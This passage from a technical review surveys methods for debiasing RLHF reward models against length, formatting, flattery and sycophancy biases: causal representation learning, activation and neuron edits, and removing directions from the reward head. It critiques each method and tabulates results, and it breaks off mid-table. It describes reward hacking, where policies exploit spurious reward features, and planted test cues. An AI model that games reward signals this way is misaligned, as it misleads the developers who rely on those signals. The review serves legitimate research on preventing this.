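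When aim and prompt always matched in training, all three models scored just below 55% on mismatched comparisons, where guessing gives 50%. All three improved as mismatched comparisons became more common in the training data. The model with separate outputs did better than the simplest one, and the adversary helped further, especially when mismatches were rare. A better architecture can therefore learn more from a few mismatched comparisons, but it can't make up for having none.

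Developers usually do not know what a labeller was aiming for, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar expect more from data collection than from architecture. They recommend asking labellers for their reasons and deliberately varying particular features of the answers, and they call random assignment of prompts and answers to labellers the gold standard. They note that their assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, and that data from several settings with different correlations may identify the causal features under weaker conditions.

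### A theorem for recovering the causal part

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, prove a result of this kind. They assume that a reversible function turns latent variables into text, and that a developer can observe a surrogate S for the spurious attribute, such as the answer's length. They call a latent variable spurious if it depends on S and non-spurious otherwise. They aim to learn a representation that contains exactly the information in the non-spurious variables, though perhaps in another form.

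The main assumption is that any event that depends on the spurious variables must become more or less likely as S changes. S needs only two values, so suppose it records whether an answer is long or short, and the latent variables are correctness and wordiness. One fits a model of the same form and requires its non-spurious representation to have the same distribution in long and short answers. If the representation depended on wordiness, some range of its values would correspond to an event involving wordiness. By assumption, that event is not equally common in long and short answers, which contradicts the requirement. The model must also be able to reconstruct the text, so it cannot meet the requirement by discarding all information.

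The theorem defines "non-spurious" only by independence from S, regardless of whether a variable makes answers better. This is awkward when S is length and correct answers tend to be longer, because correctness then counts as spurious. Huang and colleagues needed a similar independence assumption for their length regression.

The practical method, CARD, has two stages. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into random variables and rebuilds the data from them, first learns both sets of variables. Its loss adds up three terms:

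loss = reconstruction error + β × KL(learned variables, prior given S) + λ × dependence between non-spurious variables and S

The prior lets only the spurious variables shift directly with S. In the second stage, a small network learns from ordinary preference pairs to score answers using only the non-spurious variables.

On synthetic data that satisfied the assumptions, the true and learned variables predicted each other with an average R² of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect. For text, Ng and colleagues adapted the earlier test of the MMD penalty, which used the planted phrase "Yes, you are right.", and varied how often the phrase came before correct answers in the test data. CARD's lowest accuracy across the test sets was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model and 54% for the MMD penalty. In a second test, positive shoe reviews in the training data were associated with colour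 and negative ones with size. When this pairing changed, CARD's lowest accuracy was 60%, compared with 31% for the ordinary reward model and 34% for the MMD penalty.

In the shoe test, a reward model trained on both sets together already reached 55%, so most of the gain did not come from separating the variables. Dropping the spurious set added only five points, to reach 60%, though it also cut the measured bias from 0.42 to 0.15. The test also violates the theorem's condition, because sentiment in the training reviews was far from independent of the concept. A representation independent of the concept would have contained little information about sentiment, so the 60% may be partly due to incomplete separation. The language models, BERT and GPT-2, are small and old, and Ng and colleagues did not train a policy.

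A second theorem covers the case where nobody can name the spurious attribute. It assumes several labellers, each of whose rewards is a weighted sum of some of the latent variables. If the weights vary enough, the data identify the variables that all labellers share. Suppose one labeller responds to correctness, clarity and length, and another to correctness, clarity and flattery. The shared variables are then correctness and clarity, as desired. But if both respond to length, the method treats length as causal, and Ng and colleagues acknowledge that the data could not reveal this mistake. If one labeller never checks facts, correctness is no longer shared, so the method excludes it. Ng and colleagues did not test this version.

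Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, skip the latent variables and apply the independence requirement to the reward model's predictions. Their objective is

maximise I(prediction; prompt and answers) − λ × I(prediction; spurious attribute)

I is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another and is zero only if they are independent. The ordinary preference loss handles the first term. For the second, an auxiliary network uses the reward model's internal representations to predict how the two answers differ in the attribute, for example which is longer. The penalty is how much better the network predicts the pair's own attribute difference than differences taken from other pairs. Unlike the correlation penalty in ODIN, it also detects nonlinear relationships. Li and colleagues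 report better results than earlier corrections for length, format and flattery.

If a reward model's verdict is fully independent of which answer is longer, and the answers come in random order, the model must pick the longer one half the time. If the longer answer is truly better in 60% of pairs, the model gets at least 10% of pairs wrong. Li and colleagues observe that annotators' instructions favour informative answers, which tend to be longer. The weight λ controls how far the reward model moves towards this independence.

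### Two factors and an adversary

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to separate the two parts without naming any spurious attribute, using a reward model called CausalRM, which they present in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*.

1. A language model reads the prompt and answer and produces its usual internal representation.
2. An encoder turns this into two sets of random variables, a causal factor with 128 dimensions and a non-causal factor with 512. A KL penalty on each limits how much information it can carry.
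3. A reward head computes the score from the causal factor alone and learns from preference pairs in the usual way.
4. An adversarial head tries to predict the preferred answer from the non-causal factor. Its training signal reaches the encoder with the sign reversed, so the head learns to find reward information there while the encoder learns to remove it.
5. A decoder rebuilds the original representation from both factors together, which discourages the encoder from simply discarding information.

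The fourth step can move spurious attributes such as length into the causal factor, which determines the score. If longer answers win more often in the training data, length helps to predict the preferred answer, so the adversary removes it from the non-causal factor. The decoder still needs information about length and can then get it only from the causal factor. The objective separates information that predicts the labels from information that does not, but the most troublesome spurious attributes are the ones that predict the labels. The KL penalty on the causal factor may remove some of them, but it does not distinguish them from real quality.

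Yang and colleagues also prove an identification theorem, but it requires data from several environments that differ only in their spurious attributes. The causal factor must also have the same distribution in every environment. CausalRM's loss has no term that compares environments, so nothing in training enforces that condition.

The planted-prefix experiment tests the puzzle directly. Yang and colleagues put "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in HH-RLHF. If the prefixes were placed independently, a reward model that used only the prefix, and chose at random when both answers or neither had it, would be right on 80% of the training pairs. An ordinary reward model trained on the original data gets about 71% of test pairs right. In the test data, preferred and rejected answers were equally likely to have the prefix, so it did not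 help identify the preferred answer. The table also shows how well policies solved mathematics problems after PPO training with each type of reward model. GoalRM and InfoRM are earlier attempts to improve a reward model's representation, and InfoRM compresses it into a single factor without splitting it.

| Reward model | Accuracy, original training data | Accuracy, planted prefix | Policy's maths accuracy, familiar benchmarks | Policy's maths accuracy, new benchmarks |
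|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.6% | 59.2% | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 71.1% | 62.2% | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 70.8% | 66.8% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 72.3% | 70.6% | 74.0% | 89.6% |

CausalRM lost only 1.7 points to the planted prefix, although its objective encourages keeping such a cue. ODIN and the MMD penalty reached 66.7% and 67.1% with the prefix. Removing parts of CausalRM does not fully explain why it resisted the prefix. Without the adversary, accuracy fell by 3.3 points. Without the KL penalty on the causal factor, which should remove the prefix, it fell by only 0.5 points, though by 4.1 on other dialogue datasets. With both KL penalties removed, it fell by 24.6 points, to below chance. Limiting information clearly matters, but the reason is uncertain. The prefix is also only a stock phrase, like the one used to test the MMD penalty.

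For the length test, Yang and colleagues sorted preferred mathematics solutions into bins by length and compared the average normalised scores. The standard deviation across bins was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 for the MMD penalty and 0.12 for ODIN, even though the last two had length as an explicit target. Using only preferred solutions keeps quality roughly constant. But each bin mixes solutions to different problems, so, as with ODIN, similar averages across bins may hide a preference for longer answers to the same prompt.

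A test with counterfactual pairs is more convincing. Yang and colleagues replaced the final answer in 700 correct solutions with a wrong one, and in 700 wrong solutions with the correct one, leaving the working unchanged. CausalRM lowered the score in 86.1% of the first group and raised it in 86.6% of the second, compared with 65.0% and 63.7% for the ordinary reward model. A reward model that only penalized mismatches between the working and the final answer would have lowered the score in both groups. Still, CausalRM failed to lower the score for about one in seven of the solutions whose answers were made wrong.

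In policy training, CausalRM beat the ordinary reward model by more than six points on both sets of mathematics benchmarks. It beat GoalRM, which does not split the representation, by only 1.5 and 1.1 points, so most of the improvement may not require a causal factor. InfoRM's collapse was partly due to formatting, because its policy often omitted the box from which the grader read the final answer. As training went on, the policy's real accuracy tracked the reward score with CausalRM but deteriorated to varying degrees with the other reward models.

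In dialogue, a language-model judge preferred the CausalRM policy to the ordinary one in 54.8% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 12.1%, with ties in the rest. Two other judges also favoured CausalRM, but none of these win rates adjusts for length. The method adds little training time, as the mathematics reward model took 6.5 hours to train instead of 6.2.

### Reconstructing the prompt from the answer

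Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, use the prompt to decide what is relevant in an answer. If an answer addresses its prompt, a reader should be able to work out from it what was asked. Padding and flattery fit almost any prompt, so they should not help a reader do this. The method, CARP, has four steps.

1. Collect four answers to each of 20,000 prompts, three of them from different language models.
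2. Run each answer through Llama-3-8B and a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a few active features out of many. Keep the 192 strongest features.
3. Fit a linear decoder that predicts Llama's internal representation of the prompt from these features. The four answers share a prompt but differ in style, so the influence of style should average out.
4. Freeze the decoder and compute its squared error s for every answer in the preference data. A low error means that the answer fits its prompt well. Then train the reward model with the loss

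−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected) + k × (s(preferred) − s(rejected)))

When the preferred answer fits the prompt better than the rejected one, the added term is negative, and the reward model must separate the two scores further to reach the same loss. When it fits worse, the pair has less influence. Lu and colleagues show that a reward model able to fit any function would learn the ordinary score minus k × s. In theory, CARP is therefore a subtraction like the length penalties of 2024, but it uses the decoder's error instead of length.

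The size of k suggests that practice was different. For the larger of two reward models, k was 64,000. In one of the paper's examples, an answer about tacos has an error of 0.7713 and a wordier version has an error of 0.7767. Multiplied by k, that difference of 0.0054 would be about 346 points, and a lead of five points already implies a preference of more than 99%. If training used the same scale, many pairs in which the preferred answer fits the prompt better would have pushed the scores apart at full strength, and many of the others would have had almost no effect. CARP would then work more like a filter on the training data than a subtraction from the score.

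The theory also assumes that style is independent of the prompt and combines additively with the content. Lists violate the independence assumption because they are more common in answers to requests for instructions, so a list helps the decoder guess the prompt. Even when the assumptions hold, the bound on style's influence in a new answer contains a term that does not shrink with more training data, because averaging over many answers removes style from the decoder's weights but not from the new answer.

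Lu and colleagues tested the decoder on 300 preferred answers and versions rewritten to be longer or more flattering. The original had the lower error in 87.7% of cases. This fell to 79.3% when the decoder's training data had only one answer per prompt, and to 83.3% with one answer for each of 80,000 prompts, so variety among answers to the same prompt seems to help. When the decoder compared preferred answers with rejected ones, however, the preferred answer had the lower error only 48.7% of the time. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the error adds new information instead of copying the labels. But it also means that the error can't be used to tell which of two real answers people prefer, and they acknowledge that using it may reward answers that are on topic but false.

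With CARP, the nine-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8%, compared with 85.9% for RRM trained on the same data. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 89.9% on reasoning and from 63.4% to 68.9% on hard chat questions, but fell from 89.7% to 88.2% on safety. A refusal reveals less about a harmful request than a compliant answer does, so the decoder can make a good refusal look off topic. Lu and colleagues reduced this problem by switching off the extra term for the roughly 7% of pairs in which the preferred answer fitted the prompt much worse than the rejected one. With two billion parameters, CARP improved accuracy from 72.5% to 74.5%, but RRM reached 75.5%. Lu and colleagues chose k by comparing results on RewardBench itself, so the improvements look somewhat larger than they would on fresh data.

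Between longer and shorter rewrites of the same answer, the ordinary reward model's preferences split roughly 25 to 75, while CARP's split 48 to 52. The reward model scored an on-topic answer above one that drifted off topic in 64% of cases, up from 50%. Lu and colleagues did not train a policy. When they used the reward model to pick the best of eight answers, the length-controlled win rate rose only from 48.3% to 49.9%.

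### Checking the assumptions on real text

A good fit to the preference data does not confirm any of these assumptions. In the example at the start of this section, the reward for length fits perfectly. Some of the assumptions can be tested in other ways.

| Assumption | Possible check | What failure would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes occur in all combinations | Rate the answers for each named attribute and count the combinations | Accuracy holds on similar pairs but drops when the correlation reverses |
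| Labellers' aims do not affect which texts they judge | Give the same pairs to different groups at random | The score suits the people who usually ask a question and misleads others |
| Causal attributes are independent of the surrogate | Compare the share of correct answers at different lengths | The corrected score ranks long, correct answers too low |
| Labellers share no spurious attribute | Compare labels with an outside standard, such as verified solutions | The bias survives in the supposedly causal part |
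| Style is independent of the prompt | Try to predict the type of prompt from formatting alone | The score rewards whatever format is usual for that type of prompt |

Several of these checks need a measure of quality that does not come from the labellers. Mathematics and programming often have one, but there a developer can also reward correct solutions directly and has less need for a reward model. Reward models matter most for advice and open-ended writing, where there may be no independent measure to compare the labels with.

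Ng and colleagues could compare the learned latent variables with the true ones on synthetic data, but nobody knows the true ones for real text. A failed separation may therefore not be visible in the representation, and finding it requires editing one attribute and checking whether the score responds as it should. Yang and colleagues did this by swapping final answers, and their test relies on none of the theorems. It covers only attributes that someone has thought to edit, however, and it uses a fixed set of answers, which may differ from those a policy writes after training on the scores.

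## August 2025 to June 2026: editing the reward model's internals when it scores

From August 2025 onwards, several groups edited the activations of trained reward models, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as a model processes an answer, to avoid retraining for every newly discovered bias. Developers can adjust the strength of these edits, as with the length corrections of 2024. The edits can also target attributes that are hard to count in the text, if developers can find where the model represents them.

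### Averaging over the values of a style feature

*Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) works with process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the finished answer. A language model proposes next steps for a mathematics problem, the process reward model scores them, and a beam search extends only the few highest-scoring partial solutions. Some of the scores are badly wrong. One step that required x to be at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible, scored 0.973. Song and colleagues found high-scoring errors of this kind in 49.5% of the failures.

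Their explanation treats style as a confounder. Stock phrases, templates and the length of a step, together called Z, influence how a step X is written, and annotators also tend to give steps with these features a higher score Y. A model trained on such labels learns

E[Y | X] = Σ E[Y | X, Z = z] × P(Z = z | X), summed over the values z

Backdoor adjustment replaces the last factor with the overall frequency of each value:

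E[Y | do(X)] = Σ E[Y | X, Z = z] × P(Z = z)

The method, CRA, applies this formula to the reward model's activations.

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on each layer, using 190,000 steps from 18,000 solutions.
2. Label a step as hacking if it is mathematically wrong but scores highly, and label all other steps as normal. For each feature, compute t = (μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁²/n₁ + σ₀²/n₀), where μ, σ² and n are the mean activation, its variance and the number of steps in the hacking group (1) and the normal group (0). Keep the features for which t is above 4 or below −4.
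3. Sort a chosen feature's activations across all steps into bins, and record the share of steps in each bin.
4. To score a new step, set the feature to the midpoint of each bin in turn, rebuild the layer's activations, and let the rest of the model compute a score r(x, z).
5. Average these scores by frequency: corrected score = Σ r(x, z) × P(z).

Suppose a feature has the value 0 in 70% of steps, 1 in 20% and 2 in 10%. A wrong step has the value 2 and scores 0.90, but would score 0.80 with the value 1 and 0.60 with the value 0. Its corrected score is 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.67. A correct step has the value 0 and scores 0.70, but would score 0.80 with the value 1 and 0.85 with the value 2. Its corrected score is 0.735, so it now ranks above the wrong step.

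Song and colleagues tested CRA with two process reward models and three language models that wrote the steps. Average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 77.9% to 79.5% on the easier GSM8K. Accuracy rose by 0.3 to 3.6 points in all twelve combinations of reward model, language model and problem set. The researchers used the corrected scores only to guide a search and did not train a policy on them, so no policy could learn which errors still score well.

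### Whether CRA removes a confounder

Better search results do not establish that the causal explanation is right. Backdoor adjustment compares cases in which the supposed cause is the same but the confounder, Z, differs. Here the supposed cause is the text of a step, and Z is the step's style, such as whether it contains a stock phrase. Because the text determines its style, each text occurs with only one value of Z. Positivity therefore fails for every text, and no amount of data would show how annotators score the same text in another style.

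CRA fills the gap by editing an activation and taking the new score. This score is the reward model's response to an internal state that perhaps no text would produce and that no annotator has judged. Calling it E[Y | X, Z = z] assumes that the model extrapolates to these states as an annotator would. The edit formula also sets all the chosen features to the same value z at once, although features can have very different ranges and rarely move together.

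The choice of features also raises doubts. Steps in the hacking group are wrong and high-scoring, while the normal group contains correct steps and low-scoring ones. A feature that differs between the groups may therefore track anything that raises scores, including signs of sound reasoning. Comparing wrong high-scoring steps with correct high-scoring ones would have been a cleaner test. When Song and colleagues edited randomly chosen features as a control, the scores barely changed. Editing the selected features lowered the scores of hacking steps by about 0.04 on average and left those of normal steps almost unchanged. This suggests that the selected features affect the scores of hacking steps, but not necessarily that they represent style.

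Some of the labels may also be wrong. An appendix gives two more solutions as examples of hacking, one about a hyperbola and one about the roots of a polynomial. The commentary mentions a false claim that two lines are perpendicular and a missing minus sign, but neither mistake appears in the printed solutions, and their final answers, 2√5 and −256, are both correct.

The autoencoders are also not very sparse. In the layer that Song and colleagues show, an average of about 3,600 features were still active at the end of training. With so many active at once, a single feature is unlikely to correspond to one recognisable property of the text.

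### Zeroing the features that respond to formatting

Comparing texts that differ only in formatting is a more direct way to find the relevant features. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini write answers with Markdown formatting (headings, lists, bold type) and copies with the same words but no markup. Filtering left 500 pairs about code, mathematics, reasoning and everyday questions. They used existing sparse autoencoders for the Llama language model on which their main reward models are based. Only 34 to 50 features were active in each of the layers they chose.

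For each feature, they computed how much its average activation differs between the two versions of an answer, then scored the feature by strength and consistency:

feature score = mean difference / (standard deviation of the difference + ε)

Both quantities are rescaled from 0 to 1, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A feature scores highly if Markdown activates it strongly and by a similar amount in every pair. Sun and colleagues kept the ten highest-scoring features from the first ten layers. When the reward model scores an answer, SteerRM sets these features to zero and replaces the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction.

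Most of the top hundred candidates were in layers 1 to 3, where a model processes the surface form of a text. Some respond to double asterisks wherever they occur. Another responds to headings and code blocks, but an automatic description links it to software installation instructions. Even a sparse feature can therefore mix format with content.

The main test was RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs correct and incorrect answers in different styles. In easy pairs the correct answer has the more elaborate formatting, in hard pairs the incorrect answer does, and in normal pairs both have the same formatting. A reward model that ignored formatting would do about equally well on all three. Across six reward models, SteerRM raised average accuracy on hard pairs from 46.2% to 53.5% and lowered it on easy pairs from 88.1% to 83.0%. Accuracy on normal pairs fell by one point. The gap between easy and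 hard pairs shrank from about 42 points to 30, so most of the formatting bias remained.

The method also reduced a planted bias towards politeness. Sun and colleagues added phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers in 200 pairs, which lowered one reward model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%. Zeroing politeness features raised accuracy to 66.0%. Each change amounts to only nine or ten pairs.

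The edit is delicate. Using 100 pairs instead of 500 to find the features cut the same reward model's gain on hard pairs from 9.2 points to 1.4. Features found in that model also transferred badly to another model, Tulu, where accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on easy pairs and from 66.5% to 60.0% overall. Even without zeroing any features, passing activations through the autoencoder changed scores by 0.65 to 1.14 points on average, depending on the layer, so some of the effect on accuracy may come from the reconstruction itself.

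Sun and colleagues argue that debiasing requires a sparse autoencoder. As evidence, they subtracted the average difference between Markdown and plain activations from every answer's activations, and overall accuracy fell to between 47.6% and 59.5%. But this method subtracts the same amount from a plain answer as from a heavily formatted one. In one model it reversed the bias, cutting accuracy on easy pairs from 88.9% to 20.8% and raising it on hard pairs to 81.5%. A fairer comparison would remove only as much of the formatting direction as each answer contains. The projections described below do this, and they work without an autoencoder. Sun and colleagues did not train a policy either.

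### Holding style neurons at their medians

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, edited individual neurons and also trained policies. Their method, CIRM, has three steps and corrects for five attributes: length in characters, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the question, exclamation marks and bold type.

1. Run 500 examples from RewardBench through the reward model. For each neuron, compute the rank correlation between its activation at the last token and each attribute.
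2. For each attribute, select the k neurons with the highest correlations and the k with the lowest. A search over combinations of k chose about 21,500 of the 1.2 million neurons in a two-billion-parameter version of GRM, and 1,900 of the 2.2 million in FsfairX.
3. When scoring an answer, replace the activation of each selected neuron with its median over the 500 examples.

Shinoda and colleagues regard the selected neurons as a mediator m between the text x and the score r. An ordinary comparison of two answers gives the total effect of replacing one text with the other:

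r(x₁, m(x₁)) − r(x₂, m(x₂))

Fixing the neurons at the medians m\* gives a controlled direct effect:

r(x₁, m\*) − r(x₂, m\*)

In one example, FsfairX scored a well-formatted answer about autumn leaves at −3.0312, although the answer included a made-up "autumn hormone". A plain, correct answer scored −3.0468. With the neurons fixed, the scores were −3.1250 and −3.0625 respectively, so the correct answer ranked first.

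A controlled direct effect is usually hard to measure because researchers can't simply set the mediator. In a neural network they can set it exactly, so the second formula is a valid controlled direct effect of the text with these neurons held fixed. But the neurons may not carry only style, because they were selected by correlation alone. A neuron that responds to the number of facts in an answer will also correlate with length. Fixing that neuron removes legitimate information, while style can still affect the score through other neurons. The result also depends on the value chosen for m\*, as Pearl warned. Shinoda and colleagues tried setting the activations to zero and copying them from the other answer, but kept medians because they worked best on benchmarks.

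### CIRM against the length corrections

Shinoda and colleagues compared CIRM with the two corrections from 2024: the fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character and Huang and colleagues' length regression, which subtracts a curve fitted to scores and lengths. The last column gives the gap in accuracy between easy and hard pairs on RM-Bench. The other figures are percentages of pairs ranked correctly.

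| Reward model and correction | RewardBench | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, normal | RM-Bench, hard | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, none | 88.96 | 86.68 | 71.47 | 45.68 | 41.0 |
| GRM, fixed penalty | 89.13 | 84.00 | 71.56 | 51.25 | 32.8 |
| GRM, regression | 88.71 | 69.52 | 70.20 | 66.96 | 2.6 |
| GRM, CIRM | 89.13 | 86.18 | 71.87 | 47.59 | 38.6 |
| FsfairX, none | 86.68 | 88.43 | 75.74 | 49.82 | 38.6 |
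| FsfairX, fixed penalty | 89.67 | 82.39 | 77.11 | 59.55 | 22.8 |
| FsfairX, regression | 90.08 | 59.64 | 74.13 | 80.07 | −20.4 |
| FsfairX, CIRM | 86.80 | 88.95 | 75.74 | 49.04 | 39.9 |

Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that the length corrections improve accuracy on hard pairs at the expense of easy ones, while CIRM largely avoids this trade-off. But a successful correction should lose some accuracy on easy pairs, since they are easy partly because the bias favours the correct answer. CIRM avoids the loss mainly by leaving most of the bias in place, and with FsfairX the gap between easy and hard pairs widened slightly. With GRM, the regression brought the three accuracies within about three points of each other, which is close to the ideal. With FsfairX it overcorrected, and the corrected model did much worse when the correct answer had the more elaborate formatting.

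On RewardBench, CIRM raised FsfairX's accuracy by only 0.12 points, to 86.80%, while the regression reached 90.08%. RewardBench favours shorter answers, so the regression's advantage is smaller than it looks. CIRM's results were also mixed on the attributes it targets. When the preferred answer had fewer paragraphs than the other answer, CIRM lowered both reward models' accuracy by about one point.

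For the policy experiments, Shinoda and colleagues trained the policy with DPO on the best- and worst-scoring of five answers to each prompt, following Huang and colleagues' procedure. MT-Bench is a set of questions, and GPT-4o rates the answers from 1 to 10. INF, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, is far larger than the other two.

| Policy, reward model and correction | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Answer length | MT-Bench |
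|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, before DPO | 26.09% | 32.06% | 1,968 | 7.34 |
| Llama, GRM, none | 37.53% | 47.47% | 2,193 | 7.45 |
| Llama, GRM, fixed penalty | 44.49% | 40.18% | 1,571 | 7.29 |
| Llama, GRM, regression | 39.77% | 47.59% | 2,119 | 7.58 |
| Llama, GRM, CIRM | 41.89% | 50.13% | 2,201 | 7.53 |
| Llama, FsfairX, none | 37.78% | 49.74% | 2,368 | 7.64 |
| Llama, FsfairX, fixed penalty | 44.03% | 46.88% | 1,881 | 7.60 |
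| Llama, FsfairX, regression | 43.11% | 47.07% | 1,929 | 7.44 |
| Llama, FsfairX, CIRM | 39.49% | 51.19% | 2,345 | 7.62 |
| Llama, INF, none | 40.63% | 49.61% | 2,201 | 7.42 |
| Gemma-2-9B, before DPO | 48.37% | 40.19% | 1,507 | 7.83 |
| Gemma, GRM, none | 58.77% | 57.24% | 1,779 | 8.01 |
| Gemma, GRM, fixed penalty | 61.52% | 50.04% | 1,400 | 7.84 |
| Gemma, GRM, regression | 59.92% | 55.55% | 1,659 | 7.87 |
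| Gemma, GRM, CIRM | 59.19% | 56.62% | 1,739 | 7.89 |
| Gemma, FsfairX, none | 55.32% | 58.56% | 1,931 | 8.07 |
| Gemma, FsfairX, fixed penalty | 60.96% | 54.56% | 1,611 | 8.16 |
| Gemma, FsfairX, regression | 60.60% | 51.32% | 1,522 | 7.96 |
| Gemma, FsfairX, CIRM | 57.76% | 60.52% | 1,923 | 8.15 |
| Gemma, INF, none | 58.98% | 61.51% | 1,919 | 8.11 |

CIRM raised the length-controlled win rate in all four cases, by 0.4 to 4.4 points. The fixed penalty did better than CIRM in all four and the regression in three. On the plain win rate, CIRM was the best of the three corrections in every case, though with Gemma and GRM it did slightly worse than no correction. Its MT-Bench ratings rose in two cases and fell in two. Which method looks best therefore depends on whether the evaluation controls for length.

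It is also unclear why CIRM helped at all with FsfairX. After the correction, the share of training pairs in which the chosen answer was longer than the rejected one rose from 63.2% to 63.4%, and the shares for paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold type also rose slightly. Yet the length-controlled win rates improved by 1.7 and 2.4 points. In an ablation with Llama, leaving out the length neurons lowered the win rate from 39.5% to 37.1%, below the 37.8% that FsfairX achieved with no correction. Leaving out the exclamation-mark neurons had the same effect. The results vary about as much as the improvement, so these gains could be partly chance.

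With GRM, the training data did become less biased. The chosen answer had more exclamation marks than the rejected one in 61.9% of pairs, down from 67.6%, and more paragraphs in 52.1%, down from 55.9%. The effect on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, was small for both reward models. Three of the four policies improved by at most one point, and the fourth got slightly worse.

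The clearest evidence for CIRM concerns exclamation marks, which the length corrections ignore. Gemma's answers to the MT-Bench questions contained an average of 0.42 exclamation marks before DPO and 0.50 after training on uncorrected GRM scores. The average rose to 0.66 with the fixed penalty and 0.62 with the regression, even though both made the answers shorter. With CIRM it was 0.49. Checking the training pairs would not have predicted the increases under the length corrections, because both had made the chosen answers less likely to have more exclamation marks than the rejected ones. Neither correction had this effect with FsfairX, so the evidence that correcting for one attribute can increase another comes from only one reward model and is thin.

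### Confounder or mediator

*Causal Reward Adjustment* treats style as a confounder, with an arrow from style to text, while Shinoda and colleagues treat the style neurons as a mediator, with an arrow from the text to those neurons. Both graphs can be true because the first describes a writer's habits, which exist before the text and influence it, and the second describes a reward model's activations, which exist only after the model has processed the text.

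Song and colleagues draw the first graph but edit activations. An activation cannot have influenced how the text was written, so the variable they adjust for lies on the path from text to score. This makes it a mediator, for which backdoor adjustment is not valid. What CRA computes makes more sense in the language of mediation. For two answers A and B, the difference between their corrected scores is

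Σ P(z) × [r(A, z) − r(B, z)]

Each bracket is the controlled direct effect with the feature held at z, so CRA averages these effects over the feature's usual values. CIRM computes the effect with the feature held at its median. SteerRM, which has no causal graph, computes it with the feature held at zero, apart from reconstruction error.

In the earlier example with two steps, the feature's median is 0. Holding the feature at 0 gives the wrong step a score of 0.60 and the correct step 0.70, so the correct step leads by 0.10. Averaging gives it a lead of 0.065. If the score were a linear function of the feature, averaging would give the same score as holding the feature at its mean. With any of these methods, the score no longer depends on the feature's actual value in the answer.

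The distinction still matters for deciding what to fix. If annotators reward style, the labels cause the problem, and collecting labels for texts with deliberately varied style would help. Editing activations leaves the labels unchanged but stops the model from using something it learned from them. A developer can't tell from either graph whether a given neuron represents padding or useful detail.

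### Removing directions from the reward head

Edits at the very end of a reward model are easier to analyse. Most reward models compute the score from the last layer's activations h with a linear function called the reward head:

r = w · h + b

Here w is a list of weights and b a constant. Fein and colleagues look for a direction p in the activations that represents a spurious attribute. For length, they average the activations for verbose correct answers, subtract the average for concise correct answers, and rescale the result to length 1. They then remove that direction from every answer:

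h_new = h − α (p · h) p

Setting α = 1 removes the entire component of h along p. Because the head is linear, a developer can make the same edit to the weights, since w · h_new = [w − α (w · p) p] · h. The model then needs correcting only once, and scoring answers takes no extra computation.

Fein and colleagues tested the length direction by using each of five reward models to select among 64 answers to a prompt. The average size of the correlation between score and length within prompts fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the length-controlled win rate improved for four of the five models. The length regression did worse on both measures. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

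The same approach failed for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues took questions the reward models could answer by themselves and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models scored the wrong answer higher in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing a single direction could not reduce this without harmful side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. This suggests the models represent agreement with right and wrong users in much the same way.

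Removing too much can make a reward model worse. In another test, Fein and colleagues measured whether reward models prefer statements of high confidence when the answer is correct. Removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between stated confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another, because that model's preference for confidence had contained useful information. With α = 1.5, the correlation was close to zero for all five models.

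*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) removes several directions at once. Its examples come from a new benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each matching a good answer with a flawed one designed to look equally good. About two thirds of the pairs concern law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini rewrote good answers to include made-up court cases, omit part of a legal test or drop words such as "likely" where the law is uncertain. The flawed versions are on average only 1% longer, so length explains little of any preference for them. When the flawed answer dropped caveats, one reward model preferred the properly cautious answer in only 21% of pairs.

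The procedure starts from a small training set and the three or four types of flaw that a reward model handles worst.

1. For each type, find the training pairs in which the flawed answer scores higher.
2. Subtract the good answer's final activations from the flawed answer's, average the differences over these pairs, and rescale the result to length 1. This gives one direction per type.
3. Combine the directions, which may overlap, into a set of perpendicular directions U that spans the same space.
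4. Replace the head's weights with w_new = w − α U Uᵀ w.

The directions are based on very few examples. On average, 9.1 of about 20 training pairs per type fooled the reward model, and in some cases only three did. Liu and colleagues chose α separately for each model, always above 1.

For any direction v that the procedure found, w_new · v = (1 − α) w · v, so HARVE removes the direction's effect on the score at α = 1 and reverses it at larger values. Suppose flawed answers of one type outscored good ones by 0.8 points on average in the pairs that fooled the model. Setting α = 1 would reduce that advantage to zero. With α = 1.25 the flawed answers would trail by 0.2, and with α = 2.5, the largest value used, they would trail by 1.2. Such a penalty is reasonable for invented court cases, which do make an answer worse, but it differs from removing a spurious attribute's influence on the score.

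The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly before and after the edit. Targeted flaws are the ones Liu and colleagues used to derive the directions. The RM-Bench figures cover only the hard pairs.

| Reward model (billions of parameters) | α | Targeted flaws | Other flaws | RM-Bench, hard |
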